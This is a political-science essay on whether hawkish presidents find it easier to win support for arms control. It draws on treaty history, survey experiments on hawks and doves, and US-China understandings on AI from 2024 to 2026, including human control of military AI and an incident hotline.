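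In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama treated the agreement as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Congress passed a law allowing itself to disapprove the agreement, but opponents needed 60 senators to force a vote on disapproval. They got 58, including every Republican and four Democrats. Obama therefore kept the agreement with the support of 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

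Avoiding a treaty vote made the agreement easier for a successor to undo. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen. Trump campaigned against the agreement and withdrew from it on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that they did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

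Many voters had not followed the issue closely. In a survey that ended a week before the withdrawal, Pew Research Center's *Public Supports U.S. Talks With North Korea* found that only 27 per cent had heard a lot about the Iran agreement and 26 per cent had heard nothing. The withdrawal caused problems later in dealing with Iran, which began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. When President Biden tried to restore the agreement in 2021, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, and he could not give one.

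### Trump and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty ended for a different reason. In 2014, Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty banned. Obama stayed in the treaty and pressed Moscow to comply, without success. Trump announced in October 2018 that the US would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. He cited the Russian violation and complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

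America's NATO allies agreed that Russia was at fault, which made the decision easier to defend at home. Many Democrats in Congress opposed leaving but had no vote on it. A dovish president might eventually have given up on the treaty too, so this withdrawal is weaker evidence about hawks than the other two.

### How New START ended

New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once by up to five more. During his first term, Trump tried to bring China into nuclear talks, but the attempt failed in 2020. Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire and extended it for the full five years. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits.

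In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to New START's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026), he told The New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires", and said he would make a better agreement, probably with other countries in it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later, Trump said it was "badly negotiated" and being "grossly violated", and called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (DW, 2026).

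Trump's officials wanted a new treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including tactical ones, and to address China's growing arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his administration proposed multilateral talks.

Liang reports that Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging the president to negotiate a successor agreement with Russia, and that two senior House Republicans offered to work with him on modernising arms control. Neither step guaranteed 67 Senate votes for a particular treaty. Few presidents have had so much encouragement to start negotiating, but by December 2026 he had not done so.

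No binding limit has replaced New START, though Russia says it will observe the old ceilings as long as the United States does. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries had already been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

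Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China each begin by pledging to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, New START's old limit. The United States deploys 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, according to his latest figures. The pledge would require no cuts, inspections or Senate vote, so a president would hardly need a hawk's reputation to make it.

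Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen meeting "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing to America's adversaries. Democrats had mostly supported Republican presidents' treaties, but Trump returned without one.

### Trump and Kim Jong Un

Trump's meetings with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un are the closest parallel in recent American diplomacy to Nixon's trip to Beijing. In 2017, while North Korea was testing missiles that could reach the United States, Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". The next spring he agreed to meet Kim. Pew Research Center compared support for these talks with earlier support for talks with Iran.

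| Direct talks with | President | All adults in favour | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2009 | Obama | 63% | Majority | 64% |
| Iran, 2015 | Obama | 49% | 40% | 60% |
| North Korea, 2018 | Trump | 71% | 85% | 63% |

Republicans were more than twice as likely to support Trump's talks with North Korea as Obama's with Iran in 2015, while Democrats' support barely changed. The difference looks like a large advantage for a hawkish president, although the talks were with different rivals and Republicans may simply have been backing their own president. There is little sign in the survey that Trump's reputation reassured Republicans about Kim. Half of them thought North Korea's leaders were not serious about addressing concerns over their nuclear programme, almost the same share as among Democrats.

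Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Kim committed in general terms to the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean Peninsula, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. A poll taken just afterwards found that 55 per cent of Americans approved of Trump's diplomacy with North Korea, up from 34 per cent the previous October. It was the pollster's highest rating for him on any single issue, according to Lethbridge News Now's *AP-NORC Poll*. But 53 per cent thought the summit was unlikely to make North Korea give up its weapons, as Langer (2018) reports in *Skepticism remains -- but has eased -- on North Korea's nuclear intentions*.

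Politicians of both parties were more critical. Democratic leaders said Trump had given up the exercises for a vague promise, and Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said it was hard to tell what the summit had concretely achieved. Trump met Kim again despite the criticism.

At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex, his best-known site for making bomb material, in exchange for relief from the main sanctions. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon and left without an agreement. Schumer and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, praised him for walking away. Trump and Kim met once more, at the border between the Koreas in June 2019, and lower-level talks broke down that October.

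North Korea had resumed testing short-range missiles by May 2019. It resumed testing intercontinental ones in 2022 and passed a law that year declaring itself a permanent nuclear power. Outside estimates of its arsenal rose from 10–20 warheads in early 2018 to about 50 in 2025. By August 2026 Trump wanted another summit, though *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (CBS News, 2026) described him as having "nothing to show" for the first three. He toured Asia in November without seeing Kim. An expert quoted in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026) thinks Kim would talk only if Washington accepted North Korea as a nuclear state, but the American position is that he must disarm fully before receiving any concessions.

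The American public let Trump talk to Kim and suspend some military exercises, but that permission did not produce an agreement. The public never had to judge a deal that left North Korea with part of its arsenal, though the praise for Trump's walking out suggests that such a deal would have met resistance. The immediate obstacle was that each leader wanted more than the other would give, and Kim may not have been willing to disarm for any president.

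In 1994 Bill Clinton's administration reached a more limited agreement, in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Clinton did not ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty. The freeze lasted eight years, until George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the agreement collapsed. Clinton had the easier task because North Korea had fewer weapons to give up in 1994, if it had any.

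### What makes an agreement last

The Iran agreement's short life might suggest that Obama should have insisted on a treaty. Other agreements give that idea only partial support.

| Agreement | Signed or made by | Support in the Senate | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon | 88–2 | 1972–2002 | Bush withdrew |
| SALT II | Carter | No vote | Observed 1979–1986 | Reagan abandoned the limits |
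| INF Treaty | Reagan | 93–5 | 1988–2019 | Trump withdrew |
| New START | Obama | 71–26 | 2011–2026 | Expired |
| Iran agreement | Obama | 42 senators | 2015–2018 | Trump withdrew |

The three treaties that the Senate approved lasted longest. But an agreement that can win 67 votes has support in both parties from the start, and this may protect it more than its legal form does. Obama could not have found 67 votes for the Iran agreement, so he had to choose between a fragile agreement and none. Senate approval also did not protect the ABM and INF treaties once a president wanted to leave them. Carter's SALT II never received a Senate vote, but it outlasted the Iran agreement because Reagan chose to observe it.

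Hawkish presidents also left agreements that earlier hawks had signed. Bush left Nixon's treaty and Trump left Reagan's. Foreign leaders may prefer to deal with hawks because hawks can win public support at home, but that support does not bind later presidents. The rival still has to worry that one of them will leave the agreement, and Iran's demand for a guarantee shows how that worry can obstruct a new one.

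### Counting terms instead of treaties

Counting presidential terms brings back some of the hawks who are missing from the list of treaties. Republicans have held nine terms since 1961, including Trump's current one, and Democrats eight. Using Kreps and colleagues' list of agreements, and party as a rough guide to hawkishness, the record looks like this:

| | Republican presidents | Democratic presidents |
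|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed that the Senate approved | 9 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Terms in which the president signed an agreement | 5 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Terms that produced an agreement the Senate approved | 5 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The Republicans' success rate is 33 percentage points higher than the Democrats' when measured by treaties, but only 18 points higher when measured by terms (56 per cent against 38). With so few terms, one more treaty on either side would change the comparison. Some terms also passed without a treaty for reasons that had little to do with unwillingness. Reagan signed none in his first term, but by holding out he helped to obtain the INF Treaty in his second.

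The advantage has disappeared in this century. Since 2001, Republican presidents have signed one agreement on the list in four terms, and Democrats have signed one in three terms. In that time Republican presidents withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the Iran agreement and the INF Treaty, while no Democrat withdrew from a major arms limit. Biden suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023, but only after Russia had left it. Bush and Trump would probably have found it easier than a Democrat to sell a new arms limit, but for most of their time in office they were not trying to negotiate one that a rival would accept.

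## What survey experiments show about hawks and doves

Presidents choose when to approach a rival, so the historical record cannot show how voters would treat a typical hawk or dove who did so. Goldfien, citing a 2024 study by James Kim, writes that dovish leaders may pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If so, past doves' approaches to rivals look politically safer than they would have been for a less popular dove.

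Survey experiments avoid this selection effect. Researchers invent a president and a situation, then randomly assign respondents to read about either a hawk or a dove. With enough respondents, the two groups will be much alike in other ways, so a large difference in their answers must come from what they read.

### A fictional president and an Arctic dispute

Mattes and Weeks ran a survey experiment in April and May 2017 with 1,200 American adults chosen to resemble the population in gender, age, race and education. They describe it in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), and Mattes and Weeks (2018) also summarises the scenario. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, who was randomly described as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. All of them read that relations with China were very tense and that the two countries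 were at odds in the Arctic. Half then read that Richards had withdrawn American troops from the region and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had left policy unchanged.

Compared with leaving policy unchanged, withdrawing raised disapproval by about 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, giving the hawk a 23-point advantage. If respondents were randomly assigned in equal numbers, about 300 people read each combination of reputation and policy, and the margin of error on the advantage is roughly 11 points either way. The advantage is therefore very probably real, though its size is uncertain.

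Richards was equally likely to be a Democrat whether he was a hawk or a dove, so party cannot explain this gap. Nixon's and Reagan's treaties cannot show whether party or hawkishness made the difference, because both men were Republican hawks. The experiment is the best evidence that a reputation for toughness helps in its own right.

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted and asked again whether they approved of Richards. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, both kinds of president lost support, the dove much more than the hawk. When China responded with friendship, the dove still lost support, but the hawk gained some, the only gain for any president in the experiment.

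Doubts about China can't fully explain why voters would punish a dove for a gesture that worked, because China had just behaved well. Still, some respondents may have thought the dove was lucky or that the friendliness wouldn't last. The penalty fits better with the idea that conciliation makes a hawk look moderate and a dove look extreme. Mattes and Weeks found support for both explanations of the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, and more likely to regard a hawk who pursued it as a moderate.

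### From a troop withdrawal to a treaty

In the experiment, Richards withdrew troops without getting anything in return, whereas an arms limit binds both sides. That probably explains why even the hawk lost support, while most Americans favoured Kennedy's test ban and Reagan's INF Treaty. Verification should also make a president's reputation matter less, as with Kennedy's test ban. The hawk's advantage is therefore likely to be smaller for a limit the country can check, and closer to the experimental result for one it has to take on trust.

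Respondents learned the reputation and policy of a fictional president, Richards, within a few minutes and then gave their opinion. Real voters are less attentive, and few had heard much about New START when the Senate voted on it. Respondents also heard no campaign against Richards. Opponents who spent months calling a dove weak could widen the gap between hawks and doves, but respected endorsers could narrow it.

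A more basic limit is that the experiments surveyed voters rather than senators. No such survey could show whether Sam Nunn would have asked less of a hawkish president than he asked of Carter.

### What the other party adds

*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, by Trager and Vavreck, reports an earlier pair of experiments on large representative samples that varied the president's party instead of his reputation. Respondents judged a president who stayed out of a foreign crisis, won a concession, backed down after making a threat, or fought a war and won or lost it. After peaceful outcomes, independent voters approved more of Republican presidents than of Democratic ones. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republicans after lost wars. Presidents of both parties therefore benefited from acting against type, even though respondents knew only their party.

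The reaction of Congress changed these judgements. Support from Republicans in Congress raised approval of a Democratic president who chose a peaceful option, but support from Democrats in Congress helped a Republican president only if he went to war. Voters therefore seem to use the opposing party much as the pivotal senator uses an endorser in the theory of the ratification premium, and Republican support can make a Democrat who wants peace more credible. When Republicans in Congress criticized him, a Democratic president could even get higher approval by fighting and losing a war than by staying out. These results concern decisions about whether to fight, so they apply only indirectly to arms limits, but they suggest that Obama was right to put so much effort into finding Republican supporters for New START.

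In May 2018, a month before Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un, two groups of researchers disagreed about how much Trump would benefit from being a hawk. Mattes and Weeks thought he would lose less support than a dove if the meeting failed, and might gain some if it succeeded. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) doubted that he would gain much in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*. They expected some Democratic voters to oppose a deal simply because it was Trump's. They also thought the public might soon forget the summit, since even the killing of Osama bin Laden had raised Obama's approval for only a few weeks. Finally, they warned that Trump might be too hawkish to make the concessions a deal would need.

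Each side was partly right. The public responded warmly to the summit, which was closer to what Mattes and Weeks expected, although nobody can know how a dove would have fared with Kim. But a hawk's advantage in selling a deal did not help once the two leaders had failed to agree on one.

### How a hawk looks from abroad

A hawkish reputation that reassures voters at home may worry people in the rival country. Mattes and Weeks tested this for *Reacting to the Olive Branch* with two more experiments in April and May 2021. The scenario was again set in the Arctic in 2027. A fictional Russian president, with a reputation for favouring either military or diplomatic solutions, announced that he was closing some of Russia's bases and hoped to find common ground. American respondents said whether the United States should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

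In one experiment, with 2,186 respondents, the United States began with nine Arctic bases and Russia with seven. The other, with 2,389 respondents, reversed those numbers. The Russian president closed either one base or all but two.

| Stronger side in the Arctic at first | Bases Russia closed | Respondents who would close American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
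| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, about 30 per cent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and about 46 per cent if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and remained so after closing one base, hardly anyone wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made no clear difference.

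In both experiments, after the one-base gesture, respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. Mattes and Weeks had expected that a hawk could close this gap with a bigger concession. But when the United States was stronger and the Russian president closed five of his seven bases, the gap was still 28 points.

Belief in the leader's sincerity probably explains only part of the dove's advantage. In the experiment where the United States was stronger, believing that the Russian leader wanted peace was associated with a 16-point increase in support for closing American bases. A 31-point difference in that belief would account for about 5 points of the dove's 16-point advantage (0.31 × 16). Mattes and Weeks found no support for the idea that Americans preferred to reciprocate with doves because doves seemed easier to exploit.

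If Chinese leaders and voters in other countries reason like these respondents, they would be more suspicious of an offer from an American hawk than of one from a dove, and a more generous offer would do little to remove that suspicion. Mattes and Weeks expect similar scepticism towards hawks in other countries, including non-democracies. This conflicts with Goldfien's view that foreign leaders prefer to deal with hawks from democracies.

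The 2021 experiments can't settle this disagreement. Their story described Russia as a non-democracy, and Goldfien agrees that doves make more attractive partners when they lead autocracies. A fair test would ask people, preferably foreign officials, to judge an offer from an *elected* hawk. Mattes and Weeks found that respondents who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics reacted much like everyone else. But they acknowledge that real officials may know hawks have an easier time winning support at home, and may welcome a hawk's offer for that reason.

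The balance of power may matter more than leaders' reputations. Few Americans wanted to close bases when doing so would leave their country weaker than its rival. Mattes and Weeks suggest that, for the same reason, the United States may find it hard to persuade rivals to relax their defences, because it is the stronger military power. China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks while its arsenal is smaller than America's fits this pattern. A dovish American president would face the same difficulty.

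The rival leader's reputation also affects what an American president can sell at home. In November 2019, Mattes and Weeks surveyed 1,455 people in the United States and found that respondents disapproved of reconciliation more when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other country would keep its side of the bargain. An American president, hawk or dove, would therefore find it easier to defend a deal with a dovish leader like Gorbachev.

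Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that doves have more bargaining leverage abroad when their domestic opposition is hawkish, because the rival would rather settle with the dove than face a hawk later. This conflicts with Melnick and Smith's model, in which a foreign power can usually demand more from a dove. A hawkish opposition can also make a rival doubt that an agreement will last. Iran had this doubt when Biden tried to restore the nuclear agreement.

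### The appeal of looking tough

A president may avoid conciliation even when voters agree with it. In Friedman's *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, respondents rated imaginary presidential candidates with positions drawn at random from a list of 52. Respondents showed no consistent preference for hawkish policies, but on every issue they thought candidates with hawkish positions were stronger leaders. Friedman found a similar pattern in three decades of election surveys. Voters thought candidates who seemed likely to raise defence spending would be stronger leaders, even though most voters did not want to raise it.

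Kennedy's advisers relied on this effect in 1960. Fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted to spend more on defence, but the advisers believed that promising a military build-up would make Kennedy look vigorous and Nixon complacent.

Agreeing to an arms limit risks making a president look weaker, so a dove who already looks weak may refuse a limit that most voters would support. Experiments that start with a president who has already made a conciliatory gesture leave out the doves who would have decided against making one.

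The word "hawk" also appeals to many people who don't hold hawkish views. YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) surveyed 1,107 American adults in March. Half said whether they were more of a hawk, "someone who believes that military force should be used frequently", or more of a dove, who would use it rarely or never. The other half chose between the same descriptions without the words "hawk" and "dove".

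| | Republicans: hawkish | Republicans: dovish | Democrats: hawkish | Democrats: dovish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the labels | 44% | 9% | 6% | 67% |
| Without the labels | 21% | 19% | 5% | 69% |

The labels made little difference to Democrats but doubled the share of Republicans who took the hawkish side. Only about 140 Republicans answered each version, but a 23-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov concludes that polls using the labels may overstate Americans' support for military action. Given this result, it is also possible that some Republicans would follow a president with a tough reputation into an agreement, because they like the reputation more than using force. The evidence for this is indirect, since respondents answered questions about themselves.

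The gap between the parties also shows how unusual President Richards was in the versions of the experiment that made him a hawkish Democrat. Mattes and Weeks could tell respondents that this Democrat was a hawk and expect them to accept it. Outside an experiment, people often guess a politician's views from the party label, so a Democrat would have to do more than a Republican to be known as a hawk.

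### Two doves in South Korea

Presidents with the same reputation can get very different levels of public support. Han (2026), in *The International Landscape of Peace*, compares two South Korean presidents, Roh Moo-hyun and Moon Jae-in. They were political allies from the same liberal party, former human rights lawyers, and widely seen as doves. Each met North Korea's leader and obtained promises on denuclearisation. Around the time of Roh's summit in 2007, 11 per cent of South Koreans approved of his policy towards the North and 48 per cent disapproved. In 2018, 64 per cent supported Moon's policy.

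Han thinks the behaviour of other countries helps to explain such differences. In an experiment, Americans watched one of four news clips showing conflict or cooperation, either between Japan and China or between the two Koreas. People who saw Japan and China in conflict rated China more negatively and were less willing to cooperate with it. The clips about Korea had weaker effects. Han also analysed more than a million Japanese and South Korean tweets from 2017 and 2018. When tension between the United States and North Korea rose, South Koreans wrote more hostile messages about the North and about fellow South Koreans who wanted peace with it.

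This may have helped Moon, because Trump was also talking to Kim in 2018. Much else had changed in the eleven years since Roh's summit, so the comparison cannot show how much America's behaviour mattered. But half the supporters of the Liberty Korea Party, the main conservative opposition, approved of Moon's peace initiative, which shows that a dove can win over opponents without a hawk's reputation.

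## Biden's and Trump's understandings with Xi on AI, 2024–2026

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both reached understandings on AI with the same Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, within about two and a half years. Few real cases come closer to the experiments, which hold the rival fixed and change only the president. But none of these small steps limited what either country could build. Congress didn't vote on any of them, so senators never had to show whether they would trust an agreement signed by Trump more than one signed by Biden.

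The two presidents are also imperfect examples of a dove and a hawk. Biden's 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China were hawkish. Trump escalated a trade war with China in 2025, but a year later he was "remarkably warm" to Xi, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two differ more clearly in party than in hawkishness towards China.

### What each step committed the two countries to

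A dialogue commits officials to meet. A hotline lets one government warn the other when something goes wrong, which may prevent a panicked response but leaves both free to build what they like. Leaders who issue a shared statement accept a principle, and a country that violates it loses credibility but breaks no law. A binding limit legally requires countries to refrain from something, and usually specifies what is banned and how each side will check the other's compliance.

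| Step | Kind of understanding | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (Biden) | Dialogue | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden) | Shared statement | AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump) | Plan for a dialogue | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump) | Dialogue and hotline | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump) | Shared principle, announced by the American side | AI's role in major military operations |

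Only the Lima and Shenzhen understandings restrict anything, and they concern how armed forces use AI. Companies in both countries could keep training the same models as before. Neither understanding is legally binding, so the 1961 statute on arms limits did not apply and neither president needed a vote in Congress.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At their meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

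Biden and Xi themselves made more progress when they met for 90 minutes in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that they agreed for the first time that humans, rather than AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, and until then it had avoided making such a declaration in public.

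The statement required almost no change in US policy. A month earlier, a Biden administration national security memorandum had already prohibited using AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Biden had therefore persuaded Xi to endorse a rule that the United States already followed, and critics could hardly accuse him of making a concession.

The principle also had support in both parties. Ken Buck, a Republican congressman, joined three Democrats in 2023 to introduce a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 Congress included a similar statement of policy in its annual defence act. By the time of the Lima meeting, Trump had won the presidential election, so Republicans had little to gain from defeating Biden. A mild reaction to the Lima statement would be weak evidence of how the country treats doves. The Geneva talks, held six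 months before the election, are a better test.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. He and Xi set up a Board of Trade to manage tariffs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", leaving out AI, advanced chips and military technology.

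The summit produced a plan for talks about AI guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Rivals can discuss this relatively easily, because each can try to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals without having to trust the other's handling of its own models. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a similar interest in 1968, when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

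Meanwhile, the United States had eased export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict control of the most advanced ones, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. China suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. The contributor thought the summit's less noticed achievement was to start building institutions that could address each country's vulnerability to the other. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

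### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Most of the meeting concerned trade, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that they also discussed AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

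At the White House four days later, Xi sounded keener on restraint than Trump. Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi's words didn't commit China to anything specific, so they are weak evidence that he would accept a limit on Chinese developers. But they do suggest that he would at least listen to an American president who proposed one.

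The White House published the results late on 25 September. The two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that China had agreed to use the term, but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

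China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. We can therefore be fairly confident that both sides accepted what the White House announced, though we can be less confident about Shenzhen.

Neither side explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each government would have to tell the other. If an American company lost control of a model during testing but shut it down within an hour, the published terms would let Washington report this or keep quiet, and China would have no grounds for complaint either way. The channel is still useful if both governments want to send a warning,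 but it doesn't oblige them to admit an embarrassing failure.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, quickly wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He did not strictly rule out a limit agreed with China alone, which would need no global body. But together with Trump's own remarks, his statement suggests that the administration wanted the talks but not the limits they might lead to.

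### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He described these plans as a way to reduce shared risks while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

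Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. They again disagreed in public. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both remarks. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first version but might not violate the second.

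China's official account does not mention an agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with the commitment Bessent described, and Xi may well have agreed to it at the meeting. But the evidence for that specific commitment is a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

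On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. Export controls were the only measures in this period that made advanced AI harder to build, and the United States imposed them on China without its agreement.

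### The two statements on human control

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American president | Biden | Trump |
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | Launching major military operations |
| What humans must do | Make the decision | Be involved in the decision |
| Who announced it | Both governments | The American side |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Ways to check compliance | None | None announced |

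Trump's understanding with Xi covers far more military activity than Biden's. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the Shenzhen principle includes most of what Biden and Xi had agreed. It also applies to conventional attacks, which are much more common and give armed forces more reason to let software act quickly.

The Shenzhen principle requires less of humans, though. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without time to check it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent may not have intended this distinction between involvement and control, since his remarks were unscripted. A negotiated text would have to specify which is required and define a "major" operation.

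Neither statement required the United States to change much. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Lima, Biden obtained a public Chinese promise to match existing American policy. Trump may have obtained a broader promise of the same kind in Shenzhen, but the two would be comparable only if China confirmed the second one publicly.

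### Whether the dialogue has met

The White House described the session due by November as the "next" exchange, implying that it had counted an earlier one, presumably the talks between Bessent and He in New York. The session had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a formal session or an exchange of testing methods.

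Officials may have held an unpublicised session in Shenzhen, but the known record of Trump's dialogue consists of a discussion of AI at a trade meeting and an agreement to set up a hotline. Biden's dialogue had also met just once, in Geneva. Two years passed between that meeting and Trump's plan in Beijing for new talks, so the change of administration may have delayed the discussion more than the choice of president affected its results.

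### Reactions in Washington

Semafor asked three senators about Trump's plan for AI talks shortly after the Beijing summit. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would be "very wary", because he doubted China was trustworthy and expected the talks to lead to intellectual property theft. Semafor concluded that the debate did not follow party lines neatly.

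Lankford's support fits the idea that a Republican president can bring his own party along. But he also said that the talks should set parameters so that there would be "some kind of international agreement", which was more than Trump's administration seemed to want by September. He may therefore have liked the idea on its merits, and might have said the same about a Democrat's plan.

Blumenthal's answer fits less well with the theory that a hawk's signature reassures people. He objected to China, and Trump's reputation evidently did not change that. But he may not have thought of Trump as a hawk on China by then, and three senators chosen by a reporter cannot be assumed to represent the whole Senate.

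To tell whether a hawk has an advantage, we would need to compare what the same legislators said about Biden's steps and Trump's. Lankford and Blumenthal were both senators during the Geneva talks, and Kim was in the House. If Lankford had attacked Biden for talking to China about AI and then praised Trump for it, that would be good evidence that Trump had an advantage, though the advantage might come from Trump's party rather than his reputation as a hawk. The Semafor interviews do not cover Biden's talks, so we cannot use them to make this comparison.

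Democrats attacked Trump over Shenzhen, but for a different reason. Schumer accused him of bowing to adversaries, much as Republicans had accused Obama over New START. This suggests that a tough reputation does not stop the other party from calling a president weak.

Kratsios's remarks about globalism seem meant to reassure Trump's supporters. Nixon courted conservatives in a similar way before SALT I, but he was preparing senators for a vote, while Kratsios had no agreement that needed one. Kratsios's promise also didn't require the administration to give anything up, since Trump already opposed guardrails.

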